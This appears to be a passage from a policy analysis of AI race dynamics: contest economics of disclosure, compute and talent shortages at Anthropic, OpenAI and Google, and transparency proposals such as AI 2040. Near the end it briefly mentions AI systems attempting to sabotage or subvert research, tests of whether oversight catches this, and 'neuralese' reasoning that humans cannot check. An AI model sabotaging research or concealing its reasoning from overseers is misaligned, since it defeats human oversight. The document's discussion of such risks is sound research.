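*Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies how a player can use such discouragement. In the model, two players compete by spreading resources over several sites. One player has either a large or a small budget and sends a signal about it, and the other then decides how much to invest. The best signals are the ones most likely to persuade the opponent to invest nothing, and in favourable cases they almost double the sender's payoff. Paarporn and Brown assume that a strong player always reports its strength, while a weak player may pretend to be strong, and in their solution it sometimes does. A developer with a modest research speedup could have the same reason to exaggerate it, and rivals who suspect this will be harder to discourage.

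### What economists find about disclosure and entry

Most of the literature is about kinds of disclosure other than a report on research speedup. Hinnosaar studies contests in which players choose their effort in turn and the organizer decides whether later players can see earlier players' effort. He proves that total effort strictly increases with every additional disclosure. Players whose effort is visible work harder to discourage later players, who do cut back, but by less than the early players add.

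Hinnosaar (2019), in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, works out an example with three players and a prize of 100. If the players cannot see each other's effort, each exerts 22.2, for a total of 66.7. If they move in turn and everyone can see the earlier players' efforts, the first exerts 35.9, the last about 16.7, and the total rises to 78.9. Hinnosaar regards effort as desirable in research contests, so he treats this as an argument for transparency, but a reader who fears the race would treat the same result as an argument against it.

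The theorem applies less directly to the leading developers than it may seem. In this kind of contest, the order of moves makes no difference when there are only two identical players. Hinnosaar assumes that each player chooses its effort once, has no private information and faces no limit on effort. If the three firms in the example had 15 units each, every firm would use all 15 whatever it saw, and the effect would disappear.

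Experiments suggest that people respond to disclosure more than the theory predicts. In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019), participants chose between a fixed payment and entering a contest. Some entrants learned how many others had entered before deciding how much to invest. In theory this information should not change total investment, and it did not when the fixed payment was low and many people entered. But when the payment was high and few entered, disclosure raised total investment strongly, because people who knew they had few rivals spent far more than the theory predicts. The paper attributes this to enjoyment of winning and regret at having given up the fixed payment. Frontier AI is also a contest with few competitors, though regret may not affect a company board's decisions as it does a laboratory participant's.

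The same paper reviews evidence on who enters. In an experiment by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, entry and investment both rose with the prize, as in the third-firm example, but less sharply than theory predicts. They were above the predicted level for a small prize and below it for a large one. On the Chinese crowdsourcing site Taskcn, where contestants compete for money, a strong early submission that everyone could see led fewer skilled contestants to take part, which is another case of the discouraged laggard.

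In another experiment, *Entry in contests with incomplete information* (2019), more people entered when contestants were informed. Each spent about as much as an uninformed contestant, so total spending was higher. On average they earned less than they would have by staying out. If investors behave like this, disclosure could draw in more firms than the prize justifies.

Other results depend on how costs rise and on how the winner is chosen. A thesis by Liu finds that when entry is voluntary, revealing the number of entrants raises total effort if each additional unit of effort costs less than the last, and lowers it if each costs more. A hard limit is an extreme case of rising cost, which suggests that concealment would produce more effort there. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) studies contests in which the highest spender always wins and each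 player privately knows how much it values winning. When individuals compete, revealing who has entered and how much they value winning lowers average total investment, partly because a player who sees a rival that values winning more may spend nothing. When groups compete, the same disclosure increases participation, and total investment can rise or fall.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) comes closer to AI research because its firms don't know whether the problem can be solved. Two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible, and a firm that solves it can publish the solution or keep it secret. Each firm pays to stay in the race and cannot return once it leaves. A firm that hears nothing for a long time gradually concludes that the first stage cannot be solved, and quits. A firm that succeeds early publishes and collects the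 reward for that stage, while one that succeeds late stays silent and hopes that its rival will give up.

In this model, publication can keep a rival from leaving the race, because the rival learns both that the problem can be solved and how to solve it. A headline figure for research speedup would reveal only that the problem can be solved. The model has only two firms, and neither can return after leaving, so it fits a second-tier firm that is about to give up better than one that has not yet started.

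### When the labs could slow down

In all these contests, the question is whether disclosure makes anyone work harder. But a lab at maximum speed can still slow down, and it may be willing to do so only if it can tell what its rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each move at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, slower than that maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

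The firms can sometimes restrain each other without a government. Both advance at the pace of safety, and each is prepared to race if the other does. This arrangement is weaker if internal models become visible only when a company deploys them, because a firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the rival takes six months to respond, the cheating firm would gain a lead of three months' work at full speed.

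How much this matters depends on the risk. When disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race no matter how much they can see of each other's work. When it is very likely, they can hold back even with long delays. In between, they can hold back only if the delay is short enough, so telling rivals about internal models sooner can make restraint possible. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. The firms in their model know how the risk grows with capabilities, which real companies do not.

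Disclosure can have an effect even when both firms really are racing at maximum effort. They may be racing that hard because neither would be able to tell if the other slowed down.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the source of the earlier result on trust, uses a model with an even stricter limit, in which firms move at one fixed speed until they stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they learn this too slowly, both may continue until disaster occurs.

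Both models require up-to-date information about what a rival is doing. If a company published its research speedup once a year, its competitors would have a reason to value the prize more highly but still couldn't see whether the company had slowed down.

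## Whether compute and talent really hold the leaders back

A limit on compute or talent makes disclosure irrelevant only if a developer has already reached it and cannot pay to lift it. The most detailed public evidence on both points is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic states that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports the same claim from an earlier, leaked version.

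Anthropic's cash supports its claim that it has more customers than it can serve, though a company selling shares has an interest in telling investors this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. That would pay for more than seven years of compute at the rate of the first half of 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. So something other than a lack of money must have kept Anthropic from using more compute in 2026.

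Most of that cash is already earmarked, however. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. After a chip shortage in 2026, the company could run short of money by 2028.

### Which part of the supply chain is short

An AI data centre needs processors, fast memory, packaging (the step that joins the two into one unit), a building and electricity. A shortage of any one leaves the others idle, so extra money adds compute only if it goes to whichever is scarce.

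Memory has the longest forecast shortage. Chey Tae-won chairs SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix. In March 2026 he said the industry lacked wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, and would need at least four to five years to get more. Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* quotes his forecast that supply will fall more than 20% short through 2030. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market. Free Malaysia Today's *SK Hynix says memory chip crunch to persist until 2030* (2026) reports that the leading makers are expanding but are unlikely to meet demand fully before about 2030.

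SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has since given similar dates. In July he told an interviewer that the shortage would probably last beyond 2030, The Edge Singapore reported. In August he expected it to last through the end of 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). He expects 2027 to be the worst year, according to a report carried by Euronext.

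These forecasts come from a seller, who gave the July interview just after a record share offering, and a buyer who believes Kwak has a reason to sign a long contract on his terms. Still, customers are signing such contracts, and past forecasts have been too optimistic. According to Fortune (2024), the chairman of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, said in September 2023 that supply limits on AI chips would ease in about 18 months. Three years later, developers still cannot get all the compute they want.

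Packaging will not expand quickly either. SK Hynix only broke ground on its plant for packaging AI memory in Indiana in August 2026.

Microsoft's spending on data centres is the clearest case of a rich buyer that could not spend all it had planned to. In October 2026 it cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies had been late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, while analysts had expected $50.7 billion (ynet, *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*). Anthropic could face similar trouble, because either it or the cloud company Lambda can cancel $34.9 billion of their agreement if Lambda does not secure a lease on a facility in time.

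The evidence that power is the limit is weaker. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes the orders as part of a wider dispute over grid access and who pays for it. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, add new generating capacity and use less power when demand peaks. These promises suggest that electricity is hard to get, but they don't show that power is scarcer than memory. The main shortage probably also varies by company, since some may lack chips while others have chips but no building ready to house them.

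### Growth during the shortage

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity as electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than that because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew about 17-fold in those two years. Suppliers were short of chips for much of that time. By May 2024, for example, SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for that year and almost all for 2025.

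In a shortage, developers want more of a resource than they can get, but they may still get several times as much as the year before. The objection holds only if they would get no more even if they wanted it more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, based on what it believed about AI at the time.

The companies that build most of the data centres have also raised their spending plans as their expectations rose. In January 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest at least $640 billion during the year, by Fitzgerald's count. After their first-quarter results, the total was about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again, while Microsoft cut its own, and the October total was $720 billion to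 $740 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range.

Spending has probably grown faster than computing power, because buyers competing for scarce memory drive up its price. SK Hynix's profits have surged, as the fixed-supply version of the model predicts, since in that version a higher prize mostly enriches suppliers. But suppliers also respond to higher prices by investing in capacity. Micron, for example, has raised its American investment plan from $200 billion last year to over $250 billion by 2035, and cites demand for AI memory as a reason. New memory plants will make little difference in 2027 but could make a large one by 2031.

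Money may start to limit the largest builders before then. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in that period, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in. It issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new stock, and its share price fell about 11% after it reported its results, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*.

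Bank of America estimates that in 2027 the large cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion and run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Another bank, quoted in the report that Euronext carried, considers capital readily available and attributes most of this year's fundraising to choices about how to finance the companies. If Bank of America is closer to the truth, the pace of building will depend more on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI. Credible news of a large research speedup could loosen this limit on funding, but it cannot itself supply more memory chips.

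### How long a developer has to wait

Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and it has since added about $245 billion, including some leases. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a longer version of the prospectus puts all its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute and about half of it due by 2030. One group of contracts covers Google's AI chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. How hard Anthropic can race in 2029 therefore depends partly on how much compute it chose to order in 2026, and so on how much it valued winning then.

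Anthropic can get some capacity sooner by paying more. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX AI arm that makes the Grok models, has begun to rent out its data centres. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is expected in December 2026. That is about twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on compute in the first half of the year. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* cites this deal as an example of the higher prices that Anthropic now pays for scarce compute.

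SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five large developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, and part of its capacity is going to Anthropic, a competitor with stronger models. A leading developer can therefore gain compute even when the world's supply of chips is fixed, as long as another company gives some up. Anthropic has also started to buy chips itself and install them in rented buildings, which lets it look for scarce components directly.

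When a company depends on rivals for compute, they may stop selling it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's long-term cloud capacity and resell Claude, but they also compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?* reports that Anthropic tells investors these companies could restrict its access or raise the prices it pays. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from them.

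The same arrangement weakens the objection for Google. Google owns an enormous number of AI chips, but only some of them go to Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with at least $114.5 billion of computing between April 2026 and July 2033. DeepMind's researchers may well be short of compute, but that is partly because their parent company rents it to a competitor. Alphabet evidently judges that the income is worth more than the extra research. It could change its mind if it became convinced that research speedups will decide the race, although it would still have to honour its existing contracts.

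### How developers divide the compute they have

Even without more chips, a developer can choose how to divide its compute between research and serving customers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same machines can do either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. It spent $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. In 2025 the two uses were roughly equal. The figures for Anthropic are estimates from Tom's Hardware.

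| Developer and period | Training, research and internal use | Paying customers and free users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three quarters | about a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

OpenAI gave a growing share of its compute to its users, while Anthropic gave a growing share to research and internal use. OpenAI's research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips did not force either company to divide its compute this way.

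Anthropic has little compute left to move from users to research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on compute for research and internal use. Moving a quarter of the customer compute to research would have increased research compute by at most about 10%. Cutting off every user, paying or not, and using their compute for research would have increased it by at most about 51%. OpenAI had more to move in 2025, when shifting a quarter of its inference compute to research would have increased research compute by about 25%.

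Such a move costs a lot of revenue. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion while spending $2.38 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 for every dollar of serving compute, and customers were waiting for more. A company that could have sold more compute at close to that rate, but kept two thirds of its compute for itself, already gives research a very high priority. This is strong evidence for the objection, but the two thirds includes staff using Claude for ordinary office work, and Anthropic has not published how much of it goes to research.

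Developers also have to divide research compute between experiments and the final training run, which produces the model they release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs also took a small share at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%). These are shares of spending, and experiments may account for less of the actual computation because they often leave chips idle between runs.

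A company at the limit of its compute can still bring a release forward by accepting a smaller final training run. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that a larger run would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure.

If companies behind the frontier can skip experiments that others have already done, they should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

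### Researchers

Headcounts have grown almost as sharply as compute. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had about 940 employees by the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. These figures cover all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so a company can hire thousands of people in two years without finding many more who can plan a large training run.

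Pay suggests that such people are scarce. Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee per month on personnel, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). This came to $1.7 billion in a quarter, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, and about two thirds of it was stock. Technical staff in general are easier to find. Microsoft said it would cut 4,800 jobs in the same quarter and has offered voluntary departure to as many as 60,000 employees, ynet reports.

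Higher pay expands the supply of research talent less than higher prices expand the supply of chips. A leading developer that hires an experienced researcher from another, as Meta tried to do on a large scale in 2025, increases its own effort but adds nobody to the field. Such hiring has also become harder. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, about 5,100 of its 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in stock and about 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to estimates in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report based on CNN. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill.com tracks such holdings, said that very few employees leave. Employees covered by the staged selling rules could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the annual results. Some may find it easier to leave once they have sold.

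Automated research loosens this limit. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, up from 8 times in the second quarter. Even if these figures overstate the gain in productivity, writing code no longer seems to limit the company's research. Choosing good experiments may limit it instead, and people still do most of that.

However, AIs that do research need chips. Chan and colleagues note that many copies could work in parallel as long as there is compute to run them, and that a shortage could dampen the speedup. They suggest watching whether a company's compute shifts towards internal inference, which means running its own models for its own staff and agents. They also propose tracking compute as a share of all research spending. For Anthropic that share is probably above 60%, even if every employee's pay counts as research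 spending, since the company spent an average of nearly $3 billion a quarter on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

As AI takes over more of the work, the shortage of researchers increasingly becomes a shortage of compute. This supports the objection in one respect, because a company can't get more research done simply by hiring. But it also makes it easier to move existing chips from serving customers to research. A company that did this in 2023 needed people who could use the chips, and finding them took months. If AI agents can do a growing share of the work, running them on those chips provides part of the labour, and a developer could respond to news about a rival within days.

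### How long the limits last

Over a few months, the first premise is close to true for Anthropic. The company has more cash than it can spend on compute, already keeps most of its compute for its own use, and pays extra for short-term capacity. OpenAI could have moved more compute away from its users in 2025, and Google could still keep more for itself. If all three became convinced the prize was larger, their combined effort could rise somewhat within a quarter, perhaps by a tenth or more at a company willing to disappoint its customers.

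The premise that compute and talent hold the leaders back weakens after 12 to 18 months, when capacity ordered in response to the news starts to arrive. Memory supply may limit total capacity until about 2030, but the leaders can outbid other users for what there is. Few limits are fixed after that, because the number of plants, power stations and trained researchers in the 2030s depends on what people decide to pay for now.

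How much a delay of 12 to 18 months matters depends on how soon AI systems can do most AI research. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months after Anthropic's listing in November 2026. If it succeeds, much of the compute available then will come from contracts signed before anyone could react to a disclosure made now, so the objection that developers already race at maximum effort will have been roughly right for the period that mattered most. If full automation takes until the 2030s, developers will have had time to order far more compute in response to what they learned in 2026.

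## What disclosure tells rivals that they do not already know

Even a developer with room to do more will respond to a disclosure only if it learns something new. The objection's second premise is that the leading developers would learn very little. They can see what AI does for their own research and assume it does much the same for their competitors, and they get news of each other through several channels.

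### How news travels without disclosure

People who change jobs already carry much of this information between developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers have kept moving between the leading developers since. Even a researcher who honours a confidentiality agreement can steer a new employer away from an approach that failed at the old one. The AI Futures Project thinks people can often memorize algorithmic progress, and expects that researchers who regularly entered and left a secure data centre would report most of its algorithms to their governments. But a recruit knows only what their old employer was doing up to the day they left, and very few people currently leave Anthropic.

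Rivals can also learn about a developer by supplying it or investing in it. Google owns DeepMind, but it also holds a stake in Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, and sells it compute. Google therefore knows how much capacity Anthropic has ordered from it. Barrera and Waldman (2019) argue that high-tech firms sometimes make their own inputs to avoid sharing secrets with suppliers. Google can do this with AI chips, but Anthropic still relies on competitors for compute.

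Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. If Kokotajlo is right that three to nine months usually pass before the public hears of a new capability, the tests show what a competitor could do some months ago.

Some secrets come out because employees object to them. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo mentions two Google projects that drew protests from the company's staff: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. He expects an AGI project to involve fewer people, because AI would do more of the research. He is writing about secrecy towards the public, but his point also applies to competitors, since there would be fewer informed employees who could talk or take a job elsewhere. He also expects Chinese spies to gather information for Beijing, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no intelligence service to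 do this for them.

Rivals learn little about a research speedup through any of these routes. A released model shows what a competitor achieved, and an order for chips shows how much compute it wanted, but neither shows how much of the research was done by AI. An employee who changes jobs will have an opinion about that, but METR's doubts about staff surveys suggest that such opinions are often inaccurate.

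### How fast industrial secrets leak

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly information leaked to rivals. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned in detail how the product or process worked within about a year. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes the data as coming from a random sample of firms in 13 manufacturing industries that did a lot of research.

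These lags are less precise than they look. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, Belgium, with similar questions. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a decision had leaked or a competitor had copied them, but they struggled to estimate even roughly how long this had taken.

Mansfield's lags are longer than Kokotajlo's gap, although people often take fast leakage as support for the objection. If AI secrets leaked as slowly as manufacturing secrets did in the 1980s, competitors would usually learn of an advance from its announcement before it leaked. A year is also a long time in this field. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's AI research to leading 26% in six months, so a competitor that learned the first figure a year late would have been badly out of date.

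The premise therefore requires AI secrets to leak two or three times as fast as those of the firms Mansfield studied. They may well leak that fast, because a few companies recruit from the same small group of people and a rival can use a research idea without building a factory. The data on Mansfield's firms and the Flemish firms cannot settle whether they do.

Kokotajlo's gap also limits how much a disclosure rule could reveal. If a company would have announced a capability anyway, the rule gives competitors the news at most three to nine months early. A competitor that buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead could then order more that much sooner. If companies keep their best systems secret for longer, as Kokotajlo predicts, the rule gives competitors a longer head start. At least for rivals without spies, his claim that they would learn little is therefore weakest when secrecy is long, which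 is the situation that worries him most.

### What an official figure adds

An official figure for a developer's research speedup matters most to people who cannot judge rumours, such as an investor who has never worked with AI researchers. A leading developer can check rumours against its own experience. But it knows its own speedup better than its competitors', so it can still learn from a competitor's figure whether it is ahead or behind.

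The official figure can also be lower than the rumour. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had reported 8 times as much code and 4 times as much research output, and outsiders who took these numbers at face value could have concluded that the company was advancing several times as fast as before. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace that AI could explain. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times was close to a doubling but well below 4.

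A competitor that had believed the larger numbers would have learned that the gain from automating research was smaller than it thought. One that had dismissed all the numbers as marketing would have learned that the gain was larger than it thought, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The premise that competitors already know is hard to defend in either case, but it fits a competitor whose own measurements had already led it to expect something near a doubling.

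### Copying takes more than knowing

A company that knows a competitor's method works still has to reproduce it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* covers 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. If the same time ratio held for a research method that took one developer a year to build, a competitor would need about eight months to copy it.

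Imitation costs varied widely between products. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original innovation had cost. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original. Often this was because the innovator had gained practical know-how from developing related products, and no patent revealed that know-how. A developer that has spent two years organizing thousands of AI agents probably has a lot of similar know-how.

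Mansfield found that firms with large research budgets tend to adopt other firms' technology quickly, because their own work helps them understand and adapt it. He also found that an innovation spreads faster when it is more profitable. A headline figure that reveals no method could therefore still speed up imitation by convincing a competitor's managers that copying would be profitable. This effect should be small at a company that already gives most of its compute to research.

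Even publishing methods may tell rivals less than one would expect. To get a patent, a firm must describe its invention clearly enough for an expert to reproduce it, yet Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that patenting had no significant effect on whether a firm's research decisions leaked to competitors. Leaks did seem to matter, since they partly explained which firms' products competitors copied.

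This result probably arises because firms choose what to patent, and they tend to patent what competitors could find out anyway and keep the rest secret. That limits how far the result applies to AI. Anthropic did something similar when it published headline figures and removed the evidence about what drove the acceleration. Competitors learn little from such voluntary disclosures because the company picks them with that in mind. A law that required a company to publish its methods would take away this choice, so the harmlessness of voluntary disclosures is poor evidence about the effects of such a law.

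### Publishing every method

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends almost complete openness. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, describes openness between the two countries as a way to prevent racing.

Under total research transparency, the version the group prefers, the public could immediately see nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. The weights could leave the special research data centres only for other secured centres, which run the models for users. Everything else leaving the research centres would share a connection limited to about one megabyte per second, to make the weights hard to steal, and a public database would keep a copy of everything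 sent over it. At that speed, a written description of an algorithm gets out immediately, but a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days even using the whole connection. Anyone could also buy compute inside the research centres and run experiments on the newest models.

The group compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a security boundary but can go home, and American and Chinese auditors inside the boundary send out redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors must stay inside and cannot communicate with anyone outside. The group's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The estimate for total transparency is below 100% partly because some progress consists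 of large datasets that never leave. The group says it lacks security expertise and would like experts to make better estimates.

If these guesses are roughly right, they support the objection. An arrangement that filters what gets published would still leak about 70% as much as one that publishes nearly everything, mainly through researchers who remember what they saw. But the estimates concern leaks to secret projects that governments might run in breach of a treaty, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knows about Anthropic's methods today.

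The AI Futures Project also claims that sharing all methods would remove the incentive to race for better ones. It argues that a company's main advantage over competitors is its algorithms, which is lost when everyone has them. Its example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its own internal code instead of readable text. Many researchers would regret this change because they could no longer check the model's reasoning, but each company has a reason to work on it before a competitor does. With total transparency, a company would immediately see any competitor's serious attempt, and its own attempt would give it no lead.

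A much weaker form of disclosure may already give some of this reassurance. A METR staff member writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated, for a METR report on AI risk, that they did not use such architectures. A company that believes these statements has less reason to rush to adopt neuralese, although it cannot check them and would not know if a competitor changed its mind.

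The claim about incentives fits badly with Kokotajlo's view that rivals race "as hard as they can regardless". If developers ease off when the prize shrinks, their effort responds to incentives, and disclosure that makes the prize look bigger might make them work harder. The two views are compatible only if "regardless" means regardless of any increase in the prize, since a company at a hard limit cannot work harder but can still ease off if the prize becomes much smaller.

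In the contest model, for example, two labs that can each exert at most 15 units of effort will both exert all 15 as long as the prize is worth at least 60. If the prize starts at 100, their effort stays the same after any increase or a fall of up to 40%. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize shrinks by the share of algorithms that leaks. Total transparency would cut the prize to 33 and each lab's effort to about 8 units. Filtered transparency would cut the prize to 53 and effort to about 13. Algorithmic security would leave the prize at 86, and both labs would still exert all 15 units. This agrees with the group's view that moderate transparency would weaken the race much less than total transparency would.

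This reconciliation makes Kokotajlo's claim depend on how firm the limits are. As the compute ordered in response to the news arrives, developers become able to respond to good news as well as bad. The plan avoids this difficulty because the two governments would limit the pace of AI progress directly, and the change in incentives would be a second layer of defence.

Evidence from other industries also suggests that "removes" is too strong. In one of Mansfield's studies, firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection. Most of these were drugs, and outside that industry the share was below a quarter. In another study, makers of office equipment and motor vehicles said patents had been essential for none of their inventions from 1981 to 1983. So firms often had enough reason to innovate without a legal monopoly. Total transparency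 would weaken that incentive more than the loss of patents, because a firm without a patent can still keep its method secret. But developers would still compete through compute, data and customers, and some might put the money they saved on algorithms into more chips.

The group supports total transparency mainly because it thinks this would help governments and companies make better decisions and, secondarily, protect against the abuse of power. It accepts that more algorithms would reach secret projects, but considers bad regulation the greater danger.

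### Opening internal models to competitors

A narrower proposal would have a company share its internal models with researchers at other companies but keep its algorithms and training data. In the proposal's example, Anthropic has the best coding model and DeepMind has the best scientific data. At present, Anthropic can use its model to catch up in science. Under the rule, DeepMind could combine that model with its own data and stay ahead. Anthropic would therefore gain less from improving its coding model, and each company would prefer to let another pay for the next one.

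The author concedes that overall progress would probably speed up at first. Suppose two labs again have 15 units of effort each, and the leader's model doubles what it gets from every unit while the other lab has no such model. Together they achieve as much as 45 unassisted units would. If the leader has to share its model, they achieve as much as 60, a third more, without any additional chips or staff. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Still, racing at maximum effort doesn't prevent a speedup, because a lab at its limit gains as much from a better tool as any other lab.

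Any slowdown would come later, when companies decide whether to invest in the next research model. Coding models bring in a great deal of revenue, so companies would still have a strong reason to invest. The author admits that the rule would weaken only one of several motives, and notes that a slowdown is harder to coordinate when more companies are competitive. If AI systems come to do most AI research within about two years, the early acceleration might matter more than the later restraint.

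The rule would at least be easier to enforce than total transparency. An inspector would check that outsiders get the same model as the company's staff, and would not have to monitor data centres. Companies could still evade the rule by offering a weakened version or charging an absurd price. The author thinks these problems can be solved but has not yet solved them.

### Telling only some people

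A developer can also disclose information to people other than its competitors. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has had, and they rate the sensitivity of each.

| Sensitivity | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Low | AI scores on research tests; speedups reported by staff |
| Low to moderate | comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
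| Moderate | compute as a share of research spending |
| Moderate to high | defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research; number and performance of researchers; what AI systems may do without approval |
| High | use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how the company divides its compute |

Staff-reported speedups get a low rating because they are subjective and reveal little that a competitor could use. The low rating supports the objection's second premise for the headline figures people argue about most. How a company divides its compute gets a high rating because it shows the company's resources and how productively it uses them.

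However, information can be sensitive without being useful to a competitor. A company might hide how many times its AI systems tried to sabotage research, to keep customers from losing confidence in its products. Learning that number would not speed up a competitor, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing it.

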